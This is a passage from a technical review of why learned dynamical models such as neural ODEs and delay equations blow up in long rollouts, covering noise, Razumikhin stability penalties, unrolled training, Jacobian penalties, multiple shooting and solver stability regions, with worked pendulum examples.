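(This swaps the paper's labels for the present and previous weights, because only that order reproduces the pendulum's true friction.) Real velocities hardly change in 0.01 time units, so the rule predicts them well. But an error that alternates in sign grows by about 10 per cent per step. With 100 trajectories, the weights were about 0.86 and 0.14, and such an error shrank to 14 per cent of its previous size at each step.

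The present and previous states are nearly identical in the data, so large weights of opposite sign on the two almost cancel. Zhang and colleagues penalised large weights during training, but the penalty was fixed while the total prediction error grew with the number of trajectories, so adding data made the penalty relatively weaker. When they multiplied the penalty by the number of trajectories, more data no longer caused instability. Removing the previous state also stopped the blow-up, but the model then fitted the motion poorly.

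A neural delay equation also receives more inputs than the system has state variables. The state of a double pendulum has four components, but the network of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues receives two angles at 11 times, or 22 numbers. Noise-free recordings lie on a surface of at most four dimensions in this 22-dimensional input space. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that using more delays made training easier and did not harm generalisation. However, they give no blow-up rates for different numbers of delays, so their results do not show whether the extra inputs contributed to the failures they saw.

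### The double pendulum with only its angles recorded

For their main stability test, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues simulated a damped double pendulum and recorded its two angles but not its angular velocities. They trained on four trajectories and tested on four others. The noise level was 0.05. They call this a variance, but their symbol for it denotes a standard deviation elsewhere; if it is a standard deviation, the noise is about 3 degrees. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new initial weights and new noise.

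Half the models used only the ordinary loss, and the other half added a stability penalty. Both groups had about the same training loss. On the test trajectories, the median prediction of the ordinary models was stable, but the upper 95 per cent quantile exploded. The penalised models stayed stable on all four test trajectories.

With 20 runs, a single failure can move the 95 per cent quantile, so the result shows that blow-up is possible but not how common it is. The stable median suggests that fewer than half of the runs blew up.

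Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe the problem as one of sparse observations, high noise and new initial histories, but they don't vary these three conditions separately in the paper or its appendix. The appendix adds a second unstable example, a damped spring with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, but its dynamics, noise, sampling and delays all differ from the pendulum's. "Sparse" describes the number of pendulum trajectories better than their sampling in time, which was 50 observations per unit of time.

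The test trajectories were also longer, lasting 40 units of time instead of the 4 used in training. An error that grows like e^(0.2t) is only 2.2 times its original size after 4 units, but about 3,000 times after 40. A model may therefore seem stable on its training trajectories only because they end before the error grows large. One could test whether new histories matter by also running the trained models for 40 units from the training histories.

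Monsel and colleagues ran a similar long test on the Brusselator, for five times the training duration. Their augmented neural ODE, which had the lowest error over the original duration, became unstable. The delay model remained stable and gave the best long forecast. The ordinary neural ODE also remained stable, but it had never predicted the oscillation.

### A stability condition that allows swinging

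An ordinary Lyapunov function must always decrease, which is too strict when the model receives only positions. For a damped spring with V = x², V is zero each time the spring passes the centre and then rises as it moves out on the other side. If V always had to decrease, the spring could never cross the centre.

Razumikhin's method restricts V only when it is close to its highest recent value. The condition is

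dV/dt ≤ −αV(x(t)) whenever V(x(t + s)) ≤ qV(x(t)) for all s from −r to 0

where α is positive, q is slightly greater than 1 and r is the length of the window. To exceed its recent maximum, V would have to rise while it is at that maximum, and the condition forbids this. It can still rise from a low value. The state converges exponentially if V also lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖².

The window must be long enough that the restriction does not penalise correct behaviour. In the appendix's example, the position is roughly e^(−0.05t) cos t, and half a cycle ago V was 1.37 times its present value. With q = 1.01 and a window longer than half a cycle, the restriction therefore never applies to the true motion. With a window of only 1 unit, it would penalise the true motion as the spring neared the end of an outward swing. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a window of 9 units for this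 system, three times the model's longest delay.

The loss equals dV/dt + αV wherever the restriction applies and this sum is positive, and zero elsewhere. Training evaluates it at a finite number of points in the window. V is a convex network similar to Manek and Kolter's, trained together with the dynamics.

Manek and Kolter corrected the velocity, but here a correction would make the velocity jump whenever the restriction starts or stops applying. Solvers for delay equations handle jumps badly because each jump affects the solution again after every delay. A penalty avoids the jumps, and the trained model can run without evaluating V. But like the earlier penalties on Lyapunov functions, it guarantees nothing beyond the training samples.

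To cover more histories, each training step generates artificial ones by drawing random curves of the form that Gaussian process smoothing produces, with limits on their size and how quickly they vary. It then runs the model from these curves and applies the penalty along the resulting trajectories. This requires no additional recordings, because the penalty only requires the motion to settle and does not specify how. Some of the curves may be physically impossible for a double pendulum, but including them is useful if the model is unstable in those directions. Training took 52 minutes on average with the penalty and 35 without it.

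The enforced decay is very slow. The theorem behind the method gives a rate of half the smaller of α and (ln q)/r. With the pendulum settings, α = 0.01, q = 1.01 and a window of r = 2, this is 0.0025 per unit of time, or a reduction of about 10 per cent over the whole test. The penalty therefore works mainly by preventing growth, and the model learns how fast the pendulum settles from the data.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also used the loss to train controllers that act after a delay. The equations of motion were known, so no errors came from a learned model. Standard linear controllers failed to balance an inverted pendulum with a delay of 0.03 or a pole on a cart with a delay of 0.05. Controllers trained with the loss balanced both, and the loss was also zero on new trajectories.

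### How close the training histories would have to be

A further theorem extends the guarantee from training histories to new ones. If the loss is zero along trajectories from the training histories up to time T, exponential decay also holds for any new history whose distance from some training history is at most

δ = ε e^(−(L + γ)T)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, γ is the decay rate, and ε is a tolerance. The theorem does not cover histories smaller than ε. The distance between two histories is their largest difference at any time.

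For L = 2, γ = 0.5, T = 10 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −25 and δ is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Covering only the constant histories with values between −1 and 1 would take about 700 billion training histories. Covering histories that vary in time would take far more. With L = 5, δ falls to about 10⁻²⁵.

The requirement is so strict because the proof uses the worst-case growth factor e^(Lt) from the earlier error bounds. The guarantee also ends at time T. For the double pendulum, training applied the penalty over 10 units of time, but the test lasted 40. The theorem therefore cannot explain the stability of the penalised models, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

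### When noise destabilises and when it stabilises

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list noise among the conditions for instability, but the linear theory described earlier shows that noise stabilises unlearnable directions. These findings are compatible because the effect of noise depends on whether it enters the model's inputs or its targets.

Suppose the true system multiplies a deviation by 0.99 at each step, and the noise is half as large as the signal. If only the targets are noisy, fitting a straight line to 100 independent pairs gives a multiplier that is correct on average, with a standard error of 0.05. The multiplier exceeds 1, which makes the model unstable, in about 42 per cent of fits with 100 pairs and 2 per cent with 10,000. If only the inputs are noisy, the estimate is biased towards zero. It averages about 0.79 with a standard error of about 0.04, so even 100 pairs almost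 never give an unstable model.

The double pendulum models had noisy targets, but their inputs were smoothed histories and their own predictions, so the noise did not supply varied inputs near the true motion. Smoothing gives a better starting point but removes most of the noise that might have damped the extra directions. This explanation is an inference from the set-up, since Schlaginhaufen and colleagues did not compare smoothed with unsmoothed inputs.

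*LaGen* (2025), which describes a generator of successive laser scans, includes a short derivation of the stabilising effect of input noise for nonlinear networks. If the model already fits well, small input noise of variance σ² raises the average loss by about σ² times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. (The printed version has an extra factor of one half.) *LaGen* concludes that input noise ensures a spectral radius below 1, which overstates the effect. If the true multiplier is 1.2 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 100, the best-fitting multiplier is 1.19, which is still above 1.

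Monsel and colleagues argue that random measurement noise averages out as observations accumulate. Their derivation keeps only terms proportional to the noise, so it does not rule out the damping or the bias, which both come from terms proportional to the square of the noise.

In the magnetic pendulum model, adding noise to the inputs discourages the large opposite weights that make the model unstable. These weights cancel when the present and previous states are nearly equal, but not when each state has its own random error. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the inputs but not to the targets. An amplitude of 0.00008 was too weak to prevent blow-up with large datasets. At 0.0001 the model was stable for every amount of data and had its lowest error rate, but higher amplitudes quickly made it less accurate. The useful range of amplitudes spanned less than a factor of ten.

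*Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a simulator of a bending beam.

| Noise amplitude in training | One-step error | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00028 | 0.190 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00033 | 0.286 |
| 0.002 | 0.00043 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.00070 | 0.199 |

The best noise amplitude cut the rollout error almost fivefold but raised the one-step error by about half. Ten times as much noise gave no benefit, and a tenth as much was worse than none. In *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025), noise likewise reduced the error of very long rollouts of a shallow-water model but made shorter ones less accurate. The model trained without noise was the most accurate for the first 25 hours.

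Tauberschmidt and colleagues used a single simulated fluid sequence and 64-frame rollouts to test how much their corrected targets contribute. For the same displaced inputs, corrected targets gave more stable rollouts than unchanged targets at every solver setting they tried. They also ran the model from pairs of slightly different states and confirmed that the states approached each other.

*Efficient Training of Physics-enhanced Neural ODEs via Direct Collocation and Nonlinear Programming* (2025) comes closer to isolating measurement noise. It fits neural ODEs to one recording of a Van der Pol oscillator, with both state variables observed, and repeats the training 100 times at each noise level. All runs succeeded without noise, and about 95 per cent succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.5, several runs produced the wrong period or amplitude, or a trajectory that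 collapsed. The highest noise level also had a stronger penalty on the weights, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of noise. In some of the failed runs, the optimiser stopped at a poor solution or did not converge, so those runs are not evidence that a well-fitted model becomes unstable.

### Later work on incomplete data

*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) separates the effect of noise from that of the directions the data cover, which the double pendulum experiment combined. It generates stable linear systems with a spectral radius of at most 0.95 and measures how well four methods, including neural ODEs, recover their matrices. The errors of all four fell steadily as the experiment set more directions of the state in motion. Without noise, the three methods other than neural ODEs found a system consistent with the recording, though not necessarily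 the true one, as the earlier analysis of unlearnable directions predicts. The neural ODEs had larger errors at every noise level, including in the directions that the experiment covered. The comparison measures only errors in the matrices, so it does not show how many of the learned systems were unstable.

Other recent methods compensate for missing data with assumptions about energy. Hansen, Celledoni and Tapley (2025), in *Learning mechanical systems from real-world data using discrete forced Lagrangian dynamics*, work from three successive positions at a time, so they need neither measured velocities nor hidden starting values. One network represents the system's energy and another the outside forces. If friction is the only outside force, they can write it as −AᵀA times the velocity, where A is a learned matrix, which ensures that friction can remove energy but never add it. Their models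 predicted many steps ahead more accurately than neural ODEs without this structure. Even with this friction term, predictions could still blow up if the learned potential energy has no lowest value.

*Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) closes that gap by making the energy convex with its minimum at the equilibrium, so that the energy is also a Lyapunov function. The resulting models could use hidden variables in cases where unconstrained models became unstable, and they gave sensible predictions from limited data. However, they can represent only systems with a single equilibrium. *Identify then Realize* (2026) addresses how to choose the hidden variables. It first learns a state that predicts future observations, then fits energy-based dynamics to that state. It also notes that theory for partially observed systems remains limited.

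For chaotic systems, *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) feeds a few sensor readings into a recurrent network and learns the dynamics of the network's internal state. In one test, a competing autoencoder reconstructed the full field six times as accurately, but this advantage did not carry over to the learned dynamics. On a two-dimensional fluid flow, long rollouts stayed on the surface traced by the encoded data, judging by a visual comparison. That flow was quasiperiodic, meaning that its motion was regular and combined several rhythms. None of the test systems had slowly drifting parameters or intermittent bursts.

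## Experiments that change the training horizon

Researchers can also make a model more stable by letting it run on its own outputs for longer during training, which requires no new recordings or architecture. Teacher forcing reduces the one-step error only at recorded states, and a long forecast soon moves away from those states.

*Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling, 2022) describes the mismatch between training and rollout as a distribution shift. Under teacher forcing, the model's inputs are true states. After one step of a rollout, they are its own outputs, which follow a different distribution because some error always survives training. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the mismatch in terms of attractors, explaining that a learned model's attractor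 never exactly matches the true one and that teacher forcing samples only the true one.

### Unrolled training

Unrolled training starts from a recorded state, runs the model g for m steps and compares every prediction with the recording:

loss = ‖g(xₜ) − xₜ₊₁‖² + ‖g(g(xₜ)) − xₜ₊₂‖² + … (m terms)

The number m is the training horizon. The two pendulum models with multipliers of 1.01 and 0.97 have equal one-step losses, but a longer horizon gives the growing model a higher loss than the decaying one. Its squared error is 18 per cent larger after five steps and seven times as large after 50.

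There are two ways to compute the gradient. Full backpropagation follows the effect of a change in the weights through the whole rollout, including its effect on later inputs, which means multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps. The alternative treats each input as a fixed number and computes only how the weights affect the current step. Suppose the true system multiplies a single number by a and the model multiplies it by b. The squared error after s steps is (b^s − a^s)², and its full gradient is

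2s b^(s−1) (b^s − a^s)

The stopped gradient lacks the factor s. It has the right sign but is too small, and the shortfall grows at later steps. With several state components, it can also point in the wrong direction. Stopping the gradient is useful when a model combines a network with a conventional simulator, because full backpropagation requires the simulator to be differentiable, and List and colleagues point out that most existing simulators are not.

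Unrolling can also provide some information about unlearnable directions, but only through the model's own errors. Take the earlier linear example, in which component 2 is zero in every recording and its multiplier d keeps its initial value of 1.2. If the model wrongly sends a small fraction c of component 1 into component 2, then after two steps component 2 equals c(0.9 + d) times the starting value of component 1, when it should be zero. The two-step loss therefore depends on d, unlike the one-step loss. But the gradient with respect to d is proportional to c², so it shrinks as training removes the error. Once c is zero, the loss doesn't depend on d at any horizon. Training also moves d towards −0.9, where the model's errors would cancel, rather than towards its true value of 0.5. A nonlinear network never removes its errors completely, so this effect may last longer in one.

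### The pushforward method

Brandstetter and colleagues proposed the pushforward method, a form of unrolling that takes little compute. The model makes one prediction from a true state. The training program then treats that prediction as a fixed input, runs the model on it, and compares the result with the recorded state two steps after the start. It adds this error to the ordinary one-step loss.

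This method resembles training with input noise because the model learns to predict the original future from a displaced state, but the displacement comes from the model's own error. Brandstetter and colleagues found it important not to send gradients through the first step, which was faster and also seemed more stable. They were not sure why it was more stable, but suggested that it keeps the displacements large enough. With full gradients, training could reduce the error at the second step by changing the first prediction instead of teaching the model to recover from it.

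The target has the same drawback as the one used in noise training. By their account, the method directly minimises the factor by which the model multiplies a displacement. But in a chaotic system some displacements should grow, and even those that should shrink may do so slowly, as in the turbulence experiment of Dai and colleagues.

*BubbleML* (2023), a benchmark for boiling simulations, extends the method to several steps without gradient tracking, followed by one with it. (The loop in its printed pseudocode takes one more step than the training target allows for.) In both papers, the model also predicts several time steps per call, so a forecast of a given length feeds fewer predictions back into the model.

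### Exposure to predicted states and long gradients

Unrolling changes both the states a model trains on and the gradients it receives. List and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing teacher forcing, unrolling with stopped gradients and unrolling with full gradients. They trained over 400 networks to correct each step of a rough numerical solver for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the wake behind a cylinder and two-dimensional turbulence. For most settings, they trained 8 to 20 networks with different initial weights.

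Stopped gradients reduced the error by an average of 33 per cent relative to teacher forcing. The paper reports a 92 per cent improvement for full gradients in one place, but elsewhere attributes only "another 15%" to the long gradients. These figures agree if the 92 per cent means that teacher forcing had a 92 per cent higher error than full gradients. Full gradients would then have reduced the error by 48 per cent, the sum of 33 and 15, and exposure to predicted states would account for about two-thirds of that reduction.

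On prediction tasks, where the network works without a solver, unrolling with stopped gradients reduced the error by 41 per cent, and full gradients reduced it by a further 30 per cent. Small networks did best with stopped gradients and large ones with full gradients. An unrolled model uses more recorded states per update, so for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation List and colleagues gave the teacher-forced models proportionally larger batches. This did not improve them, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the advantage of unrolling.

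These percentages mostly measure short-term accuracy, because the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky tests lasted only 12 steps, about one Lyapunov time. A separate test followed the rollouts for up to 1,000 steps and recorded when the error reached a level corresponding to a hundredfold increase in the state. Models trained by teacher forcing were the most likely to reach that threshold, and those trained with full gradients were the most stable. This longer test is better evidence about blow-up, because predictions that drift from the true chaotic trajectory but stay bounded would not reach the threshold.

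### A horizon of two steps or five

*Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, by Janvier, Salomon and Meunier, shows a much sharper effect. They trained neural ODEs on three systems, using the same network design and solver for each horizon.

The first system is a body orbiting a fixed centre under gravity. The model was trained on 40 trajectories of 8 seconds each, sampled every 0.01 seconds, and tested on rollouts of 100 seconds, or 10,000 steps. The paper describes the training trajectories as shorter than a full period, but with the stated starting conditions one orbit takes 2π (about 6.3) seconds. The second system is a freely rotating rigid body, with training trajectories of 15 seconds and tests of 800 seconds. The third is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation on 256 grid points, with training trajectories of 140 steps and tests of 640.

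The table gives the results for short and longer horizons, and for short horizons with two penalties on the Jacobian.

| System | Training | Rollout loss | Velocity error | Jacobian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-body | 2 steps | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.00000142 | 5.74 |
| Two-body | 5 steps | 0.017 | 0.00000482 | 5.59 |
| Two-body | 2 steps, exact penalty | 0.010 | 0.00000114 | 5.71 |
| Two-body | 2 steps, approximate penalty | 264 | 0.00000111 | 5.72 |
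| Rigid body | 5 steps | 14,100 | 0.000000422 | 0.00784 |
| Rigid body | 10 steps | 1.62 | 0.000000501 | 0.00729 |
| Rigid body | 5 steps, exact penalty | 0.179 | 0.000000409 | 0.00045 |
| Rigid body | 5 steps, approximate penalty | 0.152 | 0.00000516 | 0.00588 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 2 steps | 4.77 × 10¹⁴ | 0.00251 | 265,560.9563 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 10 steps | 2.91 | 0.00800 | 265,560.9348 |
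| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 2 steps, exact penalty | 850,000 | 0.00247 | 265,560.9562 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 2 steps, approximate penalty | 3.59 | 0.00243 | 265,560.9558 |

On the two-body problem, lengthening the training horizon from 0.02 to 0.05 seconds of motion cut the rollout loss by more than 17 orders of magnitude, although the model's velocities became slightly less accurate. The other systems showed the same pattern. Even with the longer horizon, some rigid-body rollouts from the ten-step model diverged after about 4,000 steps.

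Janvier, Salomon and Meunier argue that longer horizons help because they improve the learned Jacobian. The Jacobian error falls in all three systems, but the evidence for this explanation is uneven. On the two-body problem, the error falls by less than 3 per cent, and the model with the exact penalty has a larger Jacobian error than the five-step model but a lower rollout loss. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the error falls by less than one part in ten million, and they estimated it from only four random directions. An average over all directions may also be the wrong measure, since one badly learned direction is enough to cause blow-up.

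The rollout loss also has a weakness, because a few exploding trajectories can determine the average. The paper reports no repeats with other initial weights, which matters because Balogh and colleagues found both stable and unstable networks among those they trained on identical data. Still, the results agree across three quite different systems, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

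None of the three systems settles at an equilibrium. The orbit and the rotating body conserve energy, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is chaotic, so the data are bounded but the motion never dies out. The results therefore do not directly show how a longer training horizon affects a model of a damped pendulum. An energy-conserving system is in one respect harder to learn, because its oscillations have no decay to offset a model error that adds energy on every cycle, and such an error eventually makes the prediction grow.

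### Penalising errors in the Jacobian

Both penalties aim to give a model trained on short rollouts the benefit of longer ones. The exact version requires the true equations. Write f for the true velocity, f̂ for the learned one, and J and Ĵ for their Jacobians. At each recorded state, the training program draws ten random directions v and penalises the average of

‖(J − Ĵ)v‖²

When the components of v are independent and have mean zero and variance one, the expected value of this expression is the sum of the squared entries of J − Ĵ. The program can compute each product directly, without forming the full matrices.

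The approximate version needs only recordings. It estimates the true velocity from successive states and penalises

‖(f̂ − f)(xₜ₊₁) − (f̂ − f)(xₜ)‖² / ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖²

which measures how quickly the velocity error changes from one recorded state to the next. This constrains the Jacobian only in the direction of travel. In directions at right angles to the trajectory, where stable data are least informative, it has no direct effect. The exact version covers those directions too, but only because the equations supply the missing information.

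The approximate penalty did worst on the rigid body. Its rollout loss there is the lowest in the table, but the learned dynamics are faulty and some trajectories collapse to zero. Because the true state always has length 1, such a collapse adds little to the loss compared with a trajectory that blows up. On the two-body problem, the penalty kept rollouts stable until about step 7,000, after which a few diverged. Without it, they stayed stable for less than 4,000 steps.

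The exact penalty delayed divergence on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and made it less severe, but did not prevent it. The equation contains a fourth derivative, so its Jacobian is very large compared with the network's, and Janvier, Salomon and Meunier found the penalty's strength hard to tune. They chose it using validation rollouts as short as the training ones. At that length all settings had almost the same error, so the choice could not take long-term stability into account.

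### What unrolling adds to the loss

Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, derive a reason why such penalties can replace unrolling. Let Δt be the time step. For a model that starts from the true state and uses a standard Runge–Kutta solver, the error after m steps is approximately

mΔt ε + ½(mΔt)² η

where ε = f − f̂ is the velocity error and η = Jf − Ĵf̂ is the error in acceleration. Training on velocities alone reduces only ε. The acceleration error splits into two parts:

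η = (J − Ĵ)f + Ĵε

The first part is the Jacobian error in the direction of travel. The second comes from the model stretching its own velocity error. This stretching can involve directions outside the data, but only in proportion to the velocity error in those directions, as in the linear example with c and d.

Interpolation-based training is closely related. It fits a smooth curve through the recordings and trains the network to match the curve's velocity at intermediate points. At a point slightly ahead of a recorded state, the velocity error is ε plus a small multiple of (J − Ĵ)f, so this training also reduces the first part of η. A penalty on the size of Ĵ limits the second part. Janvier and Meunier conclude that both methods approximate the gradients of unrolled training, and they propose penalising η itself.

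The expansion explains why the training horizon affects the rollout loss, but perhaps not the size of the effect. The weight of η relative to ε is mΔt/2. On the two-body problem, it rises from 0.01 to 0.025 when the horizon increases from two steps to five, which seems modest next to the change in the rollout loss. A small change in the learned dynamics could have moved the model across a stability boundary, but the experiments do not test this.

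On the Van der Pol oscillator, tested with three sets of initial weights, penalising η gave the lowest error, 0.000083. The test rollouts were no longer than the training trajectories, so this result provides little evidence about long-term stability. The tests on the rigid body and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation ran much longer but used a single set of initial weights. On the rigid body, penalising η worked best, outperforming the ten-step training horizon, and penalising only the size of Ĵ did worst. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the approximate penalty in the direction of travel did best. Another method, which pulls the state back to known conserved quantities, worked well on the rigid body but became unstable on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

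*Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (2026) varied the training horizon for models of incompressible fluid flow. Training on longer rollouts improved one-step maps but barely affected neural ODEs. It also made the one-step maps less accurate under physical conditions outside the training data, perhaps because longer rollouts tie the model more closely to its training conditions.

Köhler thinks that no amount of training can fully prevent divergence on hard problems, but that a model of a system that reaches a steady state may remain stable indefinitely because its target stops changing. A steady target does not guarantee stability, since the pendulum model with the multiplier 1.01 had one and still blew up.

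### Why long horizons are hard to train

Researchers do not simply train on the longest rollout they need, partly because longer rollouts take more memory and training time. Full backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the horizon. *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* (2026) trains a network inside a fluid simulation, where GPU memory limits the horizon. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, Janvier and Meunier found that training with their penalties and a two-step horizon took less time than plain training with ten steps.

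The gradients also become harder to use. In the linear model, suppose the true multiplier is 0.99 and the loss measures only the squared error after 100 steps. The gradient is about 35 billion if the learned multiplier is 1.1, but about −0.002 if it is 0.9. The loss is therefore very steep on one side of the solution and almost flat on the other, so no single step size suits both.

In *On the smoothness of nonlinear system identification*, Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019) prove a general version. For a model with Lipschitz constant L that is run for N steps during training, the table gives the order of growth of their upper bounds on the steepness of the loss and on how fast its gradient can change.

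| Model | Steepness of the loss | Rate of change of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| L < 1 | constant | constant |
| L = 1 | N | N³ |
| L > 1 | L^(2N) | L^(3N) |

For L = 1.1, the factor L^(2N) is about 7 at ten steps and about 190 million at 100. The loss is smooth where the model is contracting but can be rough elsewhere, so long rollouts are hardest to train on when the model is already unstable and most needs correcting. These factors are upper bounds, so a model with L > 1 can still have a smooth loss.

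In their pendulum experiment, they estimated two physical parameters from 1,024 samples, without a neural network. When the pendulum stayed near its lower equilibrium, fitting one long rollout recovered the parameters from most starting guesses. When a controller held it near the upright position, or when it made full rotations, the loss had many local minima, and the optimiser failed even from guesses close to the true values.

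Ko, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Homotopy-based training of NeuralODEs for accurate dynamics discovery*, found the same roughness in neural ODEs. They trained the models on a predator-prey system and plotted the loss around the trained weights. The loss was smooth for short recordings, but as the recordings became longer it developed a steep cliff and ordinary training gave worse results. Smaller networks trained by better methods matched larger ones trained in the ordinary way, so a lack of capacity did not cause the worse results.

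List and colleagues pre-trained networks on single steps of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, then increased the training horizon to find where the results deteriorated. The error exploded beyond 6 steps with stopped gradients and beyond 18 with full gradients. They attribute the first limit to the growing inaccuracy of the stopped gradient and the second to exploding gradients, which theory predicts for chaotic systems. The second explanation may be incomplete. The Lyapunov time is about 12 steps, so a small error in the true system grows only about fourfold in 18 steps. The learned model may therefore have been amplifying errors more than the true system does.

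### Multiple shooting and gradual schedules

One solution, multiple shooting, keeps the rollouts short but joins them together. It divides a recording into segments and gives each its own starting state, which the optimiser adjusts together with the model's parameters. It also requires each segment's final state to match the next segment's starting state. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when these constraints hold exactly, the problem has the same solutions as fitting one long rollout, while the roughness of the loss depends only on the length of the longest segment.

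They tested this on 200 samples from the logistic map, a one-parameter equation that is chaotic at the chosen setting. Fitting a single rollout failed from all 15 starting guesses. The optimiser found the true parameter from some of the guesses when it fitted five-step segments, and from all of them when it fitted two-step segments. In the pendulum experiment, fitting 16-step segments recovered the true parameters from every guess, including on the two data sets where the long rollout had failed.

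Ordinary unrolled training also uses short segments, but it starts each from a recorded state and does not require them to join up. This matters when the recordings are noisy. In a further test on a damped linear system, Ribeiro and colleagues added measurement noise and repeated the fit 100 times. One-step training gave biased parameters for systems that settle slowly, because its inputs were noisy measurements. Multiple shooting was almost as accurate as fitting the whole rollout, apart from a few failed runs. The accuracy of short rollouts from recorded states usually fell between that of one-step training and multiple shooting. For the slowest system, though, rollouts of 10 and 20 steps sometimes produced estimates far from the truth, and rollouts of seven steps did best.

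Multiple shooting for neural networks often replaces the exact constraints with a penalty on the gaps between segments. When Ko, Koh and colleagues compared this version with their own method, the multiple-shooting models fitted the training data well but extrapolated less accurately. On measurements of a real double pendulum, they also extrapolated less accurately than models trained the ordinary way. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between short segments in training and long rollouts in use, the problem unrolling was meant to solve.

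Another solution is to lengthen the horizon gradually. List and colleagues trained their turbulence models with horizons of one, two and then four steps, and lowered the learning rate at each stage. Starting with a long horizon gave worse results, because an untrained network's rollout can diverge before it provides a useful gradient. They also tried backpropagating through fewer steps. Leaving one initial step out of the loss and the gradient, much as the pushforward method does, helped slightly when there was no gradual schedule. Cutting the backpropagation into two or three sections did not help, and full gradients with a gradual schedule gave the best results.

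Ko, Koh and colleagues instead keep the rollout at full length and gradually remove a force that holds it near the data:

du/dt = f̂(u) − λk(u − û(t))

Here û(t) is a smooth curve through the recordings, k sets the strength of the force, and λ falls from 1 to 0 during training. The force subtracts λk from the growth rate of every small error, so a large enough k makes even an unstable model follow the recording. The loss is then smooth, and it becomes the ordinary rollout loss as λ approaches zero. If k is too large, the model follows the data regardless of its weights, and the loss becomes flat.

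This method matched or slightly improved on the training error of multiple shooting, and extrapolated better, in tests on the predator-prey system, the double pendulum and the chaotic Lorenz system, each with three sets of initial weights. It also reached its best training error in 40 to 90 per cent fewer passes through the data than ordinary training. The extrapolation tests continued past the training data only for a period equal to the length of that data, so they would not detect an instability that takes thousands of steps to appear, as in some of the rigid-body rollouts.

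## How the numerical solver used in training affects stability

Rollout training tests a neural ODE only together with the numerical solver that runs it. A low loss means that the solver's output fits the data, but the ODE's exact solutions may behave differently. The ODE may even be unstable when every training rollout decays.

### Stability regions

For the linear equation dx/dt = λx, one solver step of length h multiplies x by a number R that depends only on z = λh, while the exact solution multiplies it by e^z. Explicit Euler, the straight-line method described earlier, uses the rate at the start of the step. Implicit Euler uses the rate at the end, so it has to solve an equation for the new state. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) combines four evaluations of the rate, and the implicit midpoint rule uses the rate at the state halfway between the old and new ones.

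A solver's stability region is the set of complex numbers z for which |R(z)| is at most 1, which means the numerical solution does not grow.

| Solver | Multiplier R(z) | Stability region |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 + z | The disk of radius 1 around −1 |
| Implicit Euler | 1/(1 − z) | Everything outside the disk of radius 1 around +1 |
| RK4 | 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6 + z⁴/24 | A bounded region, from about −2.79 to 0 on the real axis |
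| Implicit midpoint | (1 + z/2)/(1 − z/2) | The left half of the plane |

The equation is stable when z lies in the left half of the complex plane. Of these four methods, only the implicit midpoint rule has exactly this half-plane as its stability region. Explicit Euler's region leaves out many stable equations, and implicit Euler's includes many unstable ones. RK4's region leaves out stable equations with very fast decay and includes a few slightly unstable ones.

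Engineers normally use the region to choose a step size for a known equation. In training, the recording fixes the multiplier and the equation has to adapt. Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, prove that for noise-free data from a linear system the best learned rate λ̂ satisfies

R(λ̂h) = e^(λh)

If the true system does not grow, the right-hand side has an absolute value of at most 1, so λ̂h lies in the solver's stability region. This condition does not require λ̂ to have a negative real part.

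### Two examples with a step of 0.1

Suppose training uses implicit Euler with a step of 0.1, and the learned rate is +30. Then z = 3 and the multiplier is 1/(1 − 3) = −0.5, so in a training rollout the state changes sign and halves at every step. But the exact solution of dx/dt = 30x grows by a factor of about 20 in each step. Under an accurate solver, an error of one millionth grows to about 10 million within one unit of time.

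With explicit Euler and a step of 0.1, a learned rate of −19 gives the multiplier 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, so the rollout decays. The learned differential equation is also stable. But if someone later runs the model with a step of 0.11, the multiplier becomes 1 − 2.09 = −1.09, and an error grows to about 5,500 times its original size after 100 steps.

Clean data from a one-variable system would not produce either rate, because e^(λh) is always positive when λ is real. Such rates matter in directions that the data barely cover, where any multiplier between −1 and 1 leaves the training rollouts almost unchanged.

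### A pendulum learned through four solvers

A learned model can also become unstable in directions that the training data covers well. The damped pendulum from the first section has eigenvalues of about −0.25 ± 3.12i near the bottom. If a camera records it every 0.1 seconds and a model fits the small swings perfectly, the matching condition determines the learned growth rate. The last column of the table gives the amplitude after ten seconds, starting from 1, when the learned equation is solved accurately.

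| Solver in training | Growth rate per second | Amplitude after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| (True pendulum) | −0.250 | 0.08 |
| Explicit Euler | −0.718 | 0.0008 |
| Implicit Euler | +0.243 | 11 |
| RK4 | −0.250 | 0.08 |
| Implicit midpoint | −0.256 | 0.08 |

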